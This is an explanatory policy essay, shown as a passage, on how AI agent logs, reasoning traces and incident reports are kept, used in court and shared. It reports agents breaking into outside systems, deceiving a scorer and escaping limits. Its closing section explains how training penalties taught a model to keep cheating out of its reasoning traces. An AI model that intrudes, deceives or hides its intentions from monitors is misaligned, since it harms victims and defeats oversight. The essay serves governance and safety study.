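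- send any network traffic an agent needs through a monitored gateway, which can give investigators a record made outside the agent's own software
- limit communication between agents to intended channels, so that investigators know where to look for it
- use computing environments only once where possible
- set criteria in advance for recognising incidents and near-misses and scoring how serious they are
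- work with independent outside auditors and evaluators

The recommended single-use environments make it harder for agents to leave messages for one another. But a company that discards the environment after each run also discards any evidence inside it that investigators might need, unless it copies the logs elsewhere first. METR's transcripts lost material in a similar way when containers reset.

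#### What it leaves to the company

The company decides whether to follow the guidance. It also decides how serious an incident is, whereas an airline does not decide whether its crash counts as an accident. Some of the practices may apply only above a certain severity. The agencies list incident severity scores as a subject for future work, so two companies could score the same police tip differently and both be following the guidance.

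#### What outside victims get

The agencies ask companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hugging Face could have used a reporting channel, because it discovered the attack itself and had to tell OpenAI. A channel would not have helped the Philadelphia police or the organisations in Anthropic's evaluations, because they did not know that anything had happened.

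Those victims depended entirely on the company that caused the problem to search its logs, recognise the event and tell them. A voluntary practice is weak protection for them, since they have no contract with the developer and no say in how long it keeps a transcript or how often it checks its logs. Anthropic did notify each government agency involved, and it kept the organisations' names out of its report partly at their request. Withholding the names was considerate, but people who use those organisations' systems may not learn from the report that an agent had been in them.

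One simple way to give victims more information would be for test agents to send their developer's name and an action identifier, like the one Shi and DiFranzo proposed, with every form they submit. If the agent had done this, a police officer who opened the tip in July could have asked Anthropic about it that day.

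## Prosecutors, lawsuits and companies' reasons to keep fewer records

Companies that watch California's lawsuit against OpenAI may decide to keep fewer records about their agents. On 3 December 2026 the US Justice Department gave them a reason to keep more, when Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is the rules, training and checks by which a company tries to prevent and detect lawbreaking by its own people. Prosecutors consider how good it is when they decide whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek.

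The memorandum covers far more than the big AI laboratories. Blanche used the official term "super intelligence", but tied it to a definition in federal law, which covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, considers this definition broad enough to include many ordinary business tools. It would include the pump factory's purchasing agent if the factory came under federal investigation.

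### What prosecutors are to ask

Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people did around the AI, including their instructions, decisions, warnings and actions, and of what the AI itself did. Two of the sample questions, as Robinson describes them, are whether independent staff could rebuild an agent's actions across the company's own systems and those of third parties, and whether the company could preserve the evidence once an investigation began.

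A reader could answer the first question fairly well from the factory's log. Entries 1 and 2 hold the instructions, entry 6 holds the supervisor's decision, and entries 3, 5 and 7 hold the agent's actions. Warnings are harder to find. If an engineer had emailed a colleague in March that the agent confused yearly consumption with order size, the warning would be in a mailbox, not in the agent log.

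Blanche also limited the guidance, which "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Under most laws, weak controls do not prove a guilty state of mind, though Robinson notes exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act. Prosecutors may give credit to a programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct. A company strengthens its case if it detects a problem early enough to fix and report it, which is difficult without a log.

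In the Department of Justice's (2026) announcement, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the guidance should give companies "predictability", which it does only in part. A company can now predict that prosecutors will ask about its logs, but not whether they will think keeping 30 days of logs was reasonable. Although a fixed retention period would be easier to follow, it would force companies with harmless agents to keep private material for no good reason.

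The memorandum adds to older guidance from the department's Criminal Division. In a September 2024 update, the division told prosecutors to consider AI risks and whether companies might be hindering whistleblowers, according to Law360's *DOJ Adds AI Risk To Corporate Compliance Program*. Prosecutors might therefore also fault a company for discouraging its engineers from writing warnings down.

### Zero data retention

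Blanche named zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. Model providers often store prompts and outputs for a while, partly to look for misuse. Under zero data retention, the provider discards both after returning the answer. An agent sends the model a request at each step, and the customer's software usually includes the earlier steps each time. The customer therefore has the whole exchange and can save it even if the provider doesn't.

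The exceptions vary by provider and service. A provider may have to keep some material by law, and it may keep the results of automated safety checks. Some features, such as letting an agent upload a file and use it days later, cannot work without storage. A customer who turns on such a feature may have less protection than the name of the arrangement suggests.

The typical buyer is a business that handles other people's confidential information, such as a hospital, a bank or a law firm, and connects its own software to a model under a negotiated contract. It has good reasons to want the arrangement. If the provider never stores the text, thieves cannot steal it from the provider, and a legal hold like the one on ChatGPT conversations cannot preserve it. For Tomas, the arrangement would mean one fewer copy of his doctor's note.

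Prosecutors are to ask whether choosing zero data retention was reasonable given the risks of the work, and whether the company kept other evidence. The second question is more useful, because a hospital that keeps its own protected log can choose zero data retention and still explain what its agent did. A company whose agent moves money will struggle to justify having neither the provider's copy nor its own.

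A full reasoning trace may be lost even if the customer is careful, because providers do not always return it and may not keep it themselves. A fair prosecutor would not blame the factory for failing to keep text it never received. Robinson also tells readers to watch how prosecutors treat companies that deleted records to comply with privacy law, which is still unclear.

### Data-breach investigations without reports

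Pilots' unions and accident investigators predicted that people would say less if courts could get the record, but they had little evidence. The evidence from companies that have had data breaches is better.

After a computer break-in, a company usually hires specialists to find out how the intruder got in. If a lawyer hires them, attorney–client privilege or the work-product rule may protect their work from disclosure in a lawsuit, so lawyers often run the whole investigation. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

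Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they routinely told investigators not to write one. This was especially common among lawyers who specialised in breaches and got much of their work from insurers. Some interviewees used "breach mill" to mean a law firm that handles thousands of incidents a year by the same routine.

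Lawyers often told investigators not to write down recommendations for better security. They restricted investigators' direct contact with the client's staff and limited who inside the company could see the conclusions. They also insisted on hiring investigators who did not know the client's network well, presumably so that a judge would see the investigators as working for the lawyer. One investigator recalled a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

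As a result, the people repairing the network may never receive a written account of how the intruder got in. Lawyers also routinely refused to give documents to insurers, regulators and the police. Insurers see many breaches and could work out which defences are effective, but only if they have the details. The study did not measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches later.

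Schwarcz and colleagues accept that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also mention a more cynical explanation, that secrecy helps lawyers stay in charge of the work. Even so, lawyers' accounts of their own routine instructions are much better evidence than a union's prediction of what pilots might do. The researchers met the same caution in their own interviews and had to rely on written notes, because they learned in early discussions that recording would make participants uncomfortable or cause them to withdraw.

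#### Would AI developers do the same?

An AI developer's lawyer could give the same instructions after an agent causes harm. Engineers would still find the fault, but they might explain it to each other only in conversation, so the next team to build an agent would have no written account of it.

Legal privilege probably won't protect an agent log, because the log exists before any lawyer is involved. After the health insurer Premera Blue Cross suffered a data breach in 2015, it tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The judge did not allow this because the audits were "normal business functions performed on a regular basis". A log that runs every day fits that description even better. A company that wants to keep such a log out of court has to avoid making it, or delete it before anyone has a reason to ask for it.

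### What Rule 37(e) punishes

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records in American federal lawsuits. It applies only if all of these are true:

1. The company should have kept the record because it was already in a lawsuit or could reasonably expect one.
2. It lost the record because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it.
3. Nobody can restore the record or replace it from another source.

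If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair that harm, such as letting the other side tell the jury about the deletion. Severe penalties require a finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the record, and even gross carelessness is not enough. If the judge finds that intent, the judge may presume that the record was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the company.

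Suppose that the factory has an American supplier, places its order on 1 March and deletes reasoning traces after 30 days. What happens next depends on when the supplier threatens to sue:

- **The letter arrives on 10 April.** The trace has already gone. If the factory had no earlier reason to expect a lawsuit, the rule does not apply.
- **The letter arrives on 20 March, and nobody stops the automatic deletion.** The factory had a duty to keep the trace and carelessly lost it. A judge can repair any harm to the supplier.
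- **The letter arrives on 20 March, and a manager shortens the limit to one week.** A judge could easily find that the manager meant to destroy the evidence, and could tell the jury to presume the worst.

The factory deletes the same text in all three cases. Courts treat the first case differently because every organisation has to delete some records, and a company cannot know before a dispute which ones will hurt it, so routine deletion removes helpful and harmful records alike. But after the letter, the factory knows exactly which order is in question.

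The US Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), a case about an accounting firm whose staff had destroyed documents on its client Enron. The court observed that companies commonly adopt retention policies partly to keep information from others, including the government, and that managers may ordinarily tell staff to follow them. It overturned the firm's conviction because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is still a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

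Agents make it harder to stop deletion in time. ComplexDiscovery points out that an agent's traces may be on two retention schedules, one at the company and one at its vendor. The factory's lawyer would have to stop deletion under both, and might not know about the vendor's.

Rule 37(e) also does not oblige anyone to create a record. A company that never logged reasoning traces has not lost any, so it faces no penalty under the rule. Blanche's questions, however, concern whether it was reasonable to run the agent without the record in the first place, although a company with a poor answer may lose only some credit with prosecutors.

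### Google's disappearing chats

Google's use of automatic deletion became the best-known test of this rule. Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over its app store. Google's one-to-one employee chats were deleted after 24 hours unless someone turned history on. This setting predated the lawsuit, but once sued, Google had a duty to preserve relevant chats. It let each employee decide which chats to save, although it could have turned off deletion for everyone under the legal hold.

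In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of the chats. He ordered Google to pay their legal costs for the dispute over preservation. That December he told the jury that it could infer the missing chats would have been unfavourable to Google, and the jury found for Epic. The instruction may have helped Epic, but the jury also heard weeks of other evidence.

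Two other judges criticised Google without punishing it. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. He wrote that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no penalty for the chats because a penalty would not have changed his decision on liability. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote in an advertising technology case that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions, but she too could decide the case without them.

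By then Google had changed its system to automatically save the chats of employees under a legal hold. The threat of penalties therefore changed what a company kept. It may not deter others much, since Google paid nothing for losing the evidence in two of the three cases.

The findings also show how a chilling effect can work in an office. Google's employees kept discussing sensitive subjects, but some moved the discussion to chats that would disappear. Their colleagues still got the information, but it was unavailable to anyone who investigated later. Pilots cannot do this during a flight, because the cockpit microphone records all their conversation there.

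Google also develops AI models, so the findings concern the habits of an AI company, though the disputes were about competition. They apply most directly to what engineers write to each other about an agent's failures. They apply less to agent logs, because software writes those, and an employee cannot easily make it switch to another channel.

The findings may also matter for zero data retention. If a company receives a subpoena about its agent and keeps discarding every prompt and output, its lawyers could argue that the arrangement predates the subpoena. But Google's chat setting also predated Epic's lawsuit, and that did not protect Google. The company would be much safer if it began saving its own copy of the prompts and outputs on the day the subpoena arrived.

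### Is there direct evidence from AI companies?

No public evidence directly shows that an AI developer has cut its agent logs, or stopped writing incident reports, for fear of lawsuits. The closest evidence is about businesses that use AI and the advice their lawyers give them.

Two litigators, Cox and Dabdoub (2026), warned company lawyers in *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'* that opponents will ask for prompts. They described a court order to produce all the prompts and outputs, including unsuccessful attempts, that one side's investigators and witnesses had used in an investigation after the lawsuit began. The court reasoned that a party that shows its successes must also show how many times it tried. For example, if a witness says a chatbot copied a song on request, it matters whether that took two attempts or 2,000.

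This is a fair rule for a trial, but it could discourage useful testing. An engineer who wants to know how often an agent misreads an email has to produce many failures on purpose, and each one creates a document. The article is evidence of what lawyers tell companies, but it does not establish that anyone has tested less.

Other companies have responded to legal uncertainty by keeping more records. *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a podcast for the law firm Reed Smith, discusses banks and other financial firms, which have legal duties to keep many business communications. Diana said that some organisations had kept Copilot records for longer because they did not know how regulators would react. His account is second-hand, and one of the speakers works for Smarsh, a company that sells archiving services.

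AI developers also need their logs more than Google needed its old chats. In 2026, Anthropic could find its models' earlier incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. So if lawsuits are making developers cautious, this will probably show first in what people write, such as warnings, chats and incident reports. Researchers could look for a fall in written incident reviews after California sued OpenAI. They would need the companies' help or another lawsuit, because outsiders learned the details of Google's habits largely through legal discovery.

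### When each pressure is stronger

A prosecutor or plaintiff can use a company's log to prove a case against it, but not having a log can make the company look careless or dishonest. Which risk is greater depends partly on what the prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove.

Suppose the factory makes pumps for the US Navy and bills the Navy for all 5,000 seals, and prosecutors suspect that someone inflated the order deliberately. The log would help the factory, because entry 1 contains an innocent instruction and entry 4 a misreading. Without those entries, the factory could only assert that the agent had made a mistake. But if the records also contained the engineer's March warning, and a manager had read it and done nothing, they would help prosecutors show that the factory knew about the problem.

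A plaintiff claiming negligence does not have to prove that anyone at the company knew about the error. It may be enough to show that a sensible company would have prevented it. Records of an honest mistake can then seriously harm the company's defence, particularly if they list things it could have done better. An honest company therefore has more reason to want a full record in a fraud investigation than in a negligence lawsuit.

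Applying Blanche's questions to each kind of record gives a rough estimate of the balance:

| Record | How it could hurt the company | What its absence could cost | Stronger pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and order | Proves what the agent did | The supplier has the order anyway, and the company cannot show that the instruction was innocent | Keep |
| Approval | Shows that a supervisor accepted the error | The company cannot show that anyone supervised the agent | Keep |
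| Reasoning trace | Shows that the agent skipped a check | The company cannot distinguish a misreading from a deliberate overcharge | Keep for risky work; delete early for the rest |
| Engineer's warning before the incident | Proves that somebody knew | Outsiders may never notice that nobody wrote it | Write less |
| Report after the incident | Lists what the company should have done | The error may recur, and prosecutors may doubt that the company fixed it | Write less, unless an authority is already asking |

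The memorandum probably has the least influence on the last two rows, even though its questions explicitly mention warnings. A prosecutor can tell that a company has no tool-call log, but not that an engineer decided against writing a warning. Asking engineers directly, under a procedure that protects them from retaliation, would reveal more than inspecting the files.

Timing also weakens the memorandum, because prosecutors usually judge a compliance programme after they have found evidence of a crime. If the missing log would have been the only evidence, they may never judge the programme, and the company will not have to explain why it kept no log.

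A company is less likely to discard its records when somebody else holds part of the evidence. Hugging Face had its own server logs in July, so OpenAI could not have concealed the attack by deleting its transcripts and would only have lost the best evidence of why the agents attacked. But a near-miss may leave no trace outside the company, which can then discard the record with little risk that anyone will ask for it.

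## Proposals to protect AI incident records from use in court

Fear of lawsuits is most likely to affect what engineers write about an agent's failures, such as a warning before an incident or a report after it. Several groups have proposed ways for companies to share information about these failures, often modelled on aviation. Most proposals would keep at least some reports from the public, but few would prevent their use in court.

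A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know the same things as someone trying to prevent the next incident.

### The report, the analysis and the log

Arguments about legal protection often treat three kinds of record as one. Suppose that outside investigators study the pump factory's order for 5,000 valve seals:

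- **The report** is what an engineer at the agent's developer writes for the investigators: "We saw this confusion in testing in March and put off fixing it."
- **The analysis** is what the investigators conclude, for example that the approval request told the supervisor too little for her to notice the error.
- **The log** is the eight entries that software stored while the agent worked.

The case for protecting an engineer's incident report is strong because the engineer could easily leave out a sentence that might be used in court. The investigators' analysis also needs protection, because they have to be free to suggest causes they cannot prove, and a company will hesitate to let them in if their opinions could decide a lawsuit. American law already keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages.

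The software writes the log before anyone investigates, whether or not the engineer is willing to be candid. Keeping the log out of court would therefore do little to encourage candour, and it would deprive the supplier of the best evidence of what the agent did.

A law can protect the report and the analysis without also protecting the log. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars courts from using the reports that companies submit under it, or records created solely to prepare them, but expressly leaves other records open to discovery. US patient safety law similarly protects what a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, but not the patient's medical record. Under a similar rule, the factory's supplier could not obtain the engineer's report, but it could still demand the log and question her under oath about what she knew in March.

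Aviation restricts access to the underlying recording, largely because it contains the crew's private conversation. An agent log can also contain private information, such as Tomas's doctor's note. A judge can protect the note by limiting who sees it, but the quantity in the order doesn't need that protection.

Leaving the log open to courts gives companies a reason to log less. Requiring companies to keep a minimum record would address this better than secrecy. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that lawmakers specify which data developers must preserve.

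The engineer's original warning is harder to protect. If she had emailed it to a colleague in March, the email would be an ordinary business record, and a shield for reports to investigators would not cover it. Companies have the most reason to discourage this kind of record. She would need a protected channel that accepts warnings and reports of near-misses before anyone has been harmed.

### How the schemes compare

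In August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, invited comments on a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*. Companies would use SAFE to report AI security incidents in confidence. California already requires some reports under SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models. The table compares SAFE, SB 53 and GovAI's recommendations with NASA's reporting system for aviation.

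| Scheme | Who receives reports | Compulsory? | What is confidential | Barred as evidence? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | NASA | No | The writer's identity, except for accidents and crimes | Only in the regulator's enforcement, with the same exceptions | Reports without names |
| SAFE (draft) | The exchange | For members, who join by choice | The initial report | No | A preliminary factual report, where appropriate, and recommendations |
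| SB 53 (law) | California's Office of Emergency Services | For "critical safety incidents" | The report, against public records requests | No | From 2027, a yearly summary of anonymised, combined data |
| GovAI's recommendations | State and EU authorities | Yes, including for near-misses | Depends on the terms of the safe harbour | Depends on the terms of the safe harbour | Lessons for the industry |

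A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from a penalty or lawsuit if they meet its conditions. GovAI recommends trialling safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports. A trial is sensible because nobody has measured how much legal protection AI companies need before they will speak openly.

### The SAFE draft

The SAFE draft comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations. The Linux Foundation lists Nvidia, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike among the members that helped to write it. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report an incident if an AI system:

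- accessed or exploited someone else's system without permission;
- breached confidential information; or
- kept probing a real target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

Members would also report certain near-misses. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, so the draft would cover cases like those Anthropic found in its old transcripts.

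A member would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Customers would hear of a credible data exposure within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The member would publish a preliminary report within 30 days, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and report on repairs within 90 days. The "legal" exception is a weakness because a company that expects a lawsuit could use it to justify publishing nothing. Incidents likely to lead to lawsuits are often the ones outsiders most need to understand.

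According to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the evidence members preserve could include prompts, traces, tool calls, approvals, model versions and a complete timeline. Reviewers would also ask whether an outside partner had undermined the safeguards a company relied on. That question would have been useful in Anthropic's case, where a partner had set up the test incorrectly.

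Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system and that the software running an agent is its "flight recorder". Aviation has different rules for pilots' reports to NASA and flight recorders. SAFE would ask for both a candid account and the recorded evidence, without the legal protection that encourages pilots to report to NASA.

According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, the draft says that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the evidence a company preserved for SAFE. Lawyers should be able to demand the log. Access to the confidential report is more worrying, because engineers who have had only four business days to investigate will have to include guesses, some of which will be wrong.

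Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026, had not joined the alliance when it published the draft. Hugging Face, which helped write the draft, was a victim of one of those incidents. Enthusiasm from companies with less to disclose is weak evidence that the developers with the most to lose from disclosure would report candidly.

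SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA. Governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers", and Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who wrote about the proposal for CircleID, notes that it includes no role for an international public institution. He proposes keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

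### California's confidential reports

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that count:

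- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results; or
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

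As enacted in 2025, SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so journalists cannot get them through a public records request. The state may still share them with the governor, the legislature, other agencies and the federal government. The exemption does not stop a court from admitting a report as evidence, or the state attorney general, who enforces SB 53, from using it against the company.

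The law also produces few reports to protect. According to GovAI, California officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for reporting. It caused no known death or injury. The agents tried to deceive a scorer, but under the law deception must also materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Soon after the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident showed the need for better rules on sharing information.

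New York has adopted California's definition, so it has the same gap. In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

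### Sharing among companies

Some AI developers already share information under an agreement that restricts how it can be used. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed the agreement in March 2025 to cover information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* names Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or testing models.

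A contract like this can stop Google from using OpenAI's report to win customers, but an injured outsider can still ask a court for the report because they never signed the contract. The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but gives no figures.

The Forum and GovAI disagree about whether reporting near-misses should be compulsory. GovAI wants it to be, because a voluntary system captures only what companies choose to disclose. The Forum thinks most near-misses should be shared through voluntary channels, since a broad duty could overwhelm the authorities with unimportant reports. It also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report.

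A narrower duty would address much of the Forum's concern. It could require developers to report any case in which an agent got past a security control, even if nobody was harmed, and let them share less serious anomalies voluntarily. Sharing an anomaly should neither create a duty to report it nor excuse a company from an existing duty.

### A federal review board

A review board could investigate incidents itself instead of waiting for companies to explain them. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress proposed such a board in November 2026. An earlier bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) describes an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board". The heads of the federal standards institute, the cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency and the Treasury would each select members, and the board would also include experts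 from outside government.

The most important provisions for such a board are the power to demand transcripts and a legal limit on what others may do with engineers' statements to it. Without that power, the board would depend on an invitation, as METR did at OpenAI. The limit would give engineers less reason to say only what their lawyers have approved. If the board could demand records but the law did not limit their use, it might get complete logs but very guarded interviews.

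The board would need to keep the statements it collects separate from the company's records. Otherwise, a company could hand over its transcripts and later tell a court that they had become confidential. ICAO's rule similarly leaves the original sources available to the police.

### What other industries do

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability. The threat of fines deters some people from reporting voluntarily, and a body that promises leniency cannot easily punish anyone. They suggest that governments pursuing both goals may need separate systems.

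After an AI incident, a company could be required to send the authorities a short notice of what its agent did and whom it affected. Its engineers could then give a separate body a protected written explanation of why the incident happened. The authorities could use the notice and the log to investigate and punish the company, but they could not use the engineers' explanation.

Other industries also collect reports from many sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%. An AI incident may similarly leave evidence with a cloud provider, a customer or a victim, so a scheme that collects reports only from developers will miss some of that evidence.

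Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting, so their review cannot show that separate systems caused the success. A better test would compare industries that changed their systems at different times. Their findings are still a reason not to have the same office collect candid confessions and impose fines based on them.

### Could a company hide damaging facts in a protected report?

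The American law on cyberattack reports protects only documents created solely for the report, so a company cannot protect an old email by attaching it. Courts can also still hear other evidence of the facts in a report. An engineer who tells investigators about a test, for example, cannot refuse to discuss it in court merely because she has already reported it.

It is harder to stop a company from replacing its internal reviews with protected reports. Engineers who used to write a review after each failure might write only to the protected body, and a litigant would lose a document that would otherwise have existed. Lawyers already cause a similar loss after data breaches when they tell investigators not to write a report. Lawmakers could require the company to keep an unprotected factual file with the log, the timeline and the repairs, and protect only the engineers' opinions and admissions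 about causes.

Protection should also have conditions. An AI scheme could set a short deadline for reporting, as aviation does. A company that knowingly left out important facts would lose the protection, so it could not disclose a minor fault to shield a serious one.

### What would victims lose?

People and organisations harmed by an AI agent may have no evidence of their own. The organisations whose systems Claude models entered during Anthropic's tests had not noticed the intrusions, and someone rejected by a hiring agent may never learn why. Victims need to be told about the incident, whether or not a court may use the report. SAFE's duty to notify affected organisations would help them even if the report stayed confidential.

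Access to the log is less useful to victims who cannot pay someone to interpret it. To analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, METR needed a lot of expensive model use, which OpenAI provided free. Unlike a large company, a rejected job applicant could not pay for a similar study during a lawsuit. Protecting all of the investigators' analysis from use in court would therefore hurt poorer victims most.

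The investigators could publish their factual findings and let courts use them, while keeping their opinions about fault out of evidence. The applicant could then rely on a finding that the agent had marked her down because of a year of illness, without reconstructing the agent's decision herself. If she still lacked essential evidence, a judge could review the protected material in private, as Canadian judges do with cockpit recordings.

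### Pilots and AI companies

Pilots can die from their own mistakes, and they can lose their licences. But an AI developer is a company with products to sell, and its managers are usually safe from the harm its agents cause. In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, especially after the incidents of 2026.

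The contrast is only partial, because the FAA's limits on using flight data protect airlines as well as crews. But those limits do not protect an airline from a passenger's claim for compensation, and there is no obvious reason to give AI companies more protection than airlines have.

IAPS's earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggested protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues against a blanket safe harbour, because liability for severe harm makes a developer's other duties effective. A reporting scheme can address both concerns by reducing penalties for companies that report promptly and honestly while leaving them liable for the harm. IAPS also suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually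 as they take part in good faith, which would reward reporting without taking anything from victims.

The White House appears to favour reducing penalties. Its AI task force has urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. Leniency from a federal agency would not by itself stop a private lawsuit or a suit like California's.

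Individual engineers have the strongest claim to protection. Like pilots, they could lose their careers, and they may know why an agent failed. A law could stop employers from punishing engineers for what they tell investigators, and keep those statements out of any case against the engineers, without reducing what companies owe victims.

### Who would notice a missing report?

Flores also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without anyone reporting it, whereas outsiders often cannot see what an agent does. He gave the example of ROME, an agent that escaped its limits during training at Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected this, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem. They traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps with the agent's training records.

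Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists. Such a record would be useful, but it could also make the industry look safer than it is, because companies would choose what to report. GovAI's proposals for independent investigations and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer would make it harder for companies to leave incidents out.

People outside the company can also report incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A scheme could collect reports from customers and cloud providers and compare them with the developer's. It could also withdraw protection from a developer that knew about an incident but did not report it before someone else did.

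In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI, gave agents an impossible task, and the agents tried to break into the live website of the research group Epoch AI. Both organisations published accounts the following month, though no regulator required them to. Trajectory even described a gap in its supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, attributes this candour to the certainty that the other side would publish. But nobody was harmed, so neither organisation had much reason to fear a lawsuit. A company facing a large claim might have written much less.

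## What happens when a model is trained on its recorded reasoning

When a model's reasoning trace loses its most useful passages, the usual cause is training. A penalty for admitting misconduct can remove the admission from the trace without changing the conduct. An engineer may also leave things out of an incident report, but for fear of a lawsuit.

### How a penalty can change the trace but not the conduct

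Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A common version works like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. Each time it writes a reasoning trace and then acts, and chance makes the attempts differ.
2. A grader, usually a program or another model, gives each attempt a score called the reward.
3. The training software adjusts the model so that the text and actions in above-average attempts become more likely, and those in below-average attempts less likely.
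4. The cycle repeats with new tasks, often for hundreds of rounds.

Developers usually try to grade only the result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this makes traces informative because training then shapes the trace only through its contribution to a good result. The trace may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

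Suppose the purchasing agent's developer gives 10 points for an order placed at once and 8 for a slower one placed after checking with a colleague. The developer then sees traces in which the agent decides to skip the check, and deducts 5 points for each trace that mentions skipping it.

| What the agent does | Reward before the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the check and mentions it in the trace | 10 | 5 |
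| Skips the check without mentioning it | 10 | 10 |
| Checks with a colleague | 8 | 8 |

The penalty may do some good, because the model now gets more reward for checking than for skipping the check and admitting it. But it gets the most reward for skipping the check without mentioning it. If a few attempts happen to leave out the admission, training will make attempts like them more common, even if the model has not worked this out and does not intend to hide anything.

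### What penalties did in practice

In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, while a second model read its reasoning traces and lowered the reward when they revealed cheating. A little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour, but with more, the model learned to keep its intentions out of the traces and still cheated often.

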